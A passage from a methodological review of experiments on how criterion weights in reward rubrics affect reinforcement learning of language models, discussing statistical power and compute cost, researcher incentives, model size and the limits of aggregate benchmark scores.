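A gain over equal weights also doesn't prove that weights need to change during training. Both saturation methods shift weight towards harder criteria, and a designer could do some of that in advance with fixed weights. The most convincing test would compare each method with the best fixed weights from a wide search, using the same total compute for both.

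### How small an effect these experiments could detect

Most of these experiments can't detect small effects. In the five repeated runs by Zhang and colleagues, average accuracy over six benchmarks had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point difference at the usual threshold of two standard errors takes about four runs per weight, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 54. One pass through ProSR's reinforcement learning data takes about 1,312 GPU-hours, so comparing two weights with 54 runs each would take roughly 140,000 GPU-hours.

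Few developers would spend that much to gain half a point, and they don't need to for a benchmark average. The cost is a problem mainly when the average hides a rare failure, and then measuring the failure directly on many responses is usually cheaper than repeating the training.

The researchers' aims may also have influenced which results they looked for. Deng and colleagues ran their sweep to show that their method didn't depend on careful tuning, so a flat result helped their case. Yang and colleagues were proposing a way to choose weights, so they needed equal weights to do worse. That doesn't make either result wrong, but the two groups also tested different things. The flat sweep changed a few weights by at most a factor of two and used the same weights for every prompt, while ICW set new weights for each prompt based on which items were important or overlapped.

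None of the models in these experiments has more than 30 billion parameters, and the results give no clear sign that larger models are less sensitive to the weights. In the comparison with GPT-4o's weights, the difference from equal weights was largest for the largest model. That could be a coincidence, since the comparison included only three models from two generations.

The choice of outcome is a further limitation, because an overall score can look flat while one criterion loses most of its improvement, as in the earlier example with two conflicting criteria. The sweep of multimodal rewards reports accuracy on five benchmarks for each setting, but not how often the reasoning steps were correct, although one of the weights applied to those steps. The ICW training results are also overall scores.
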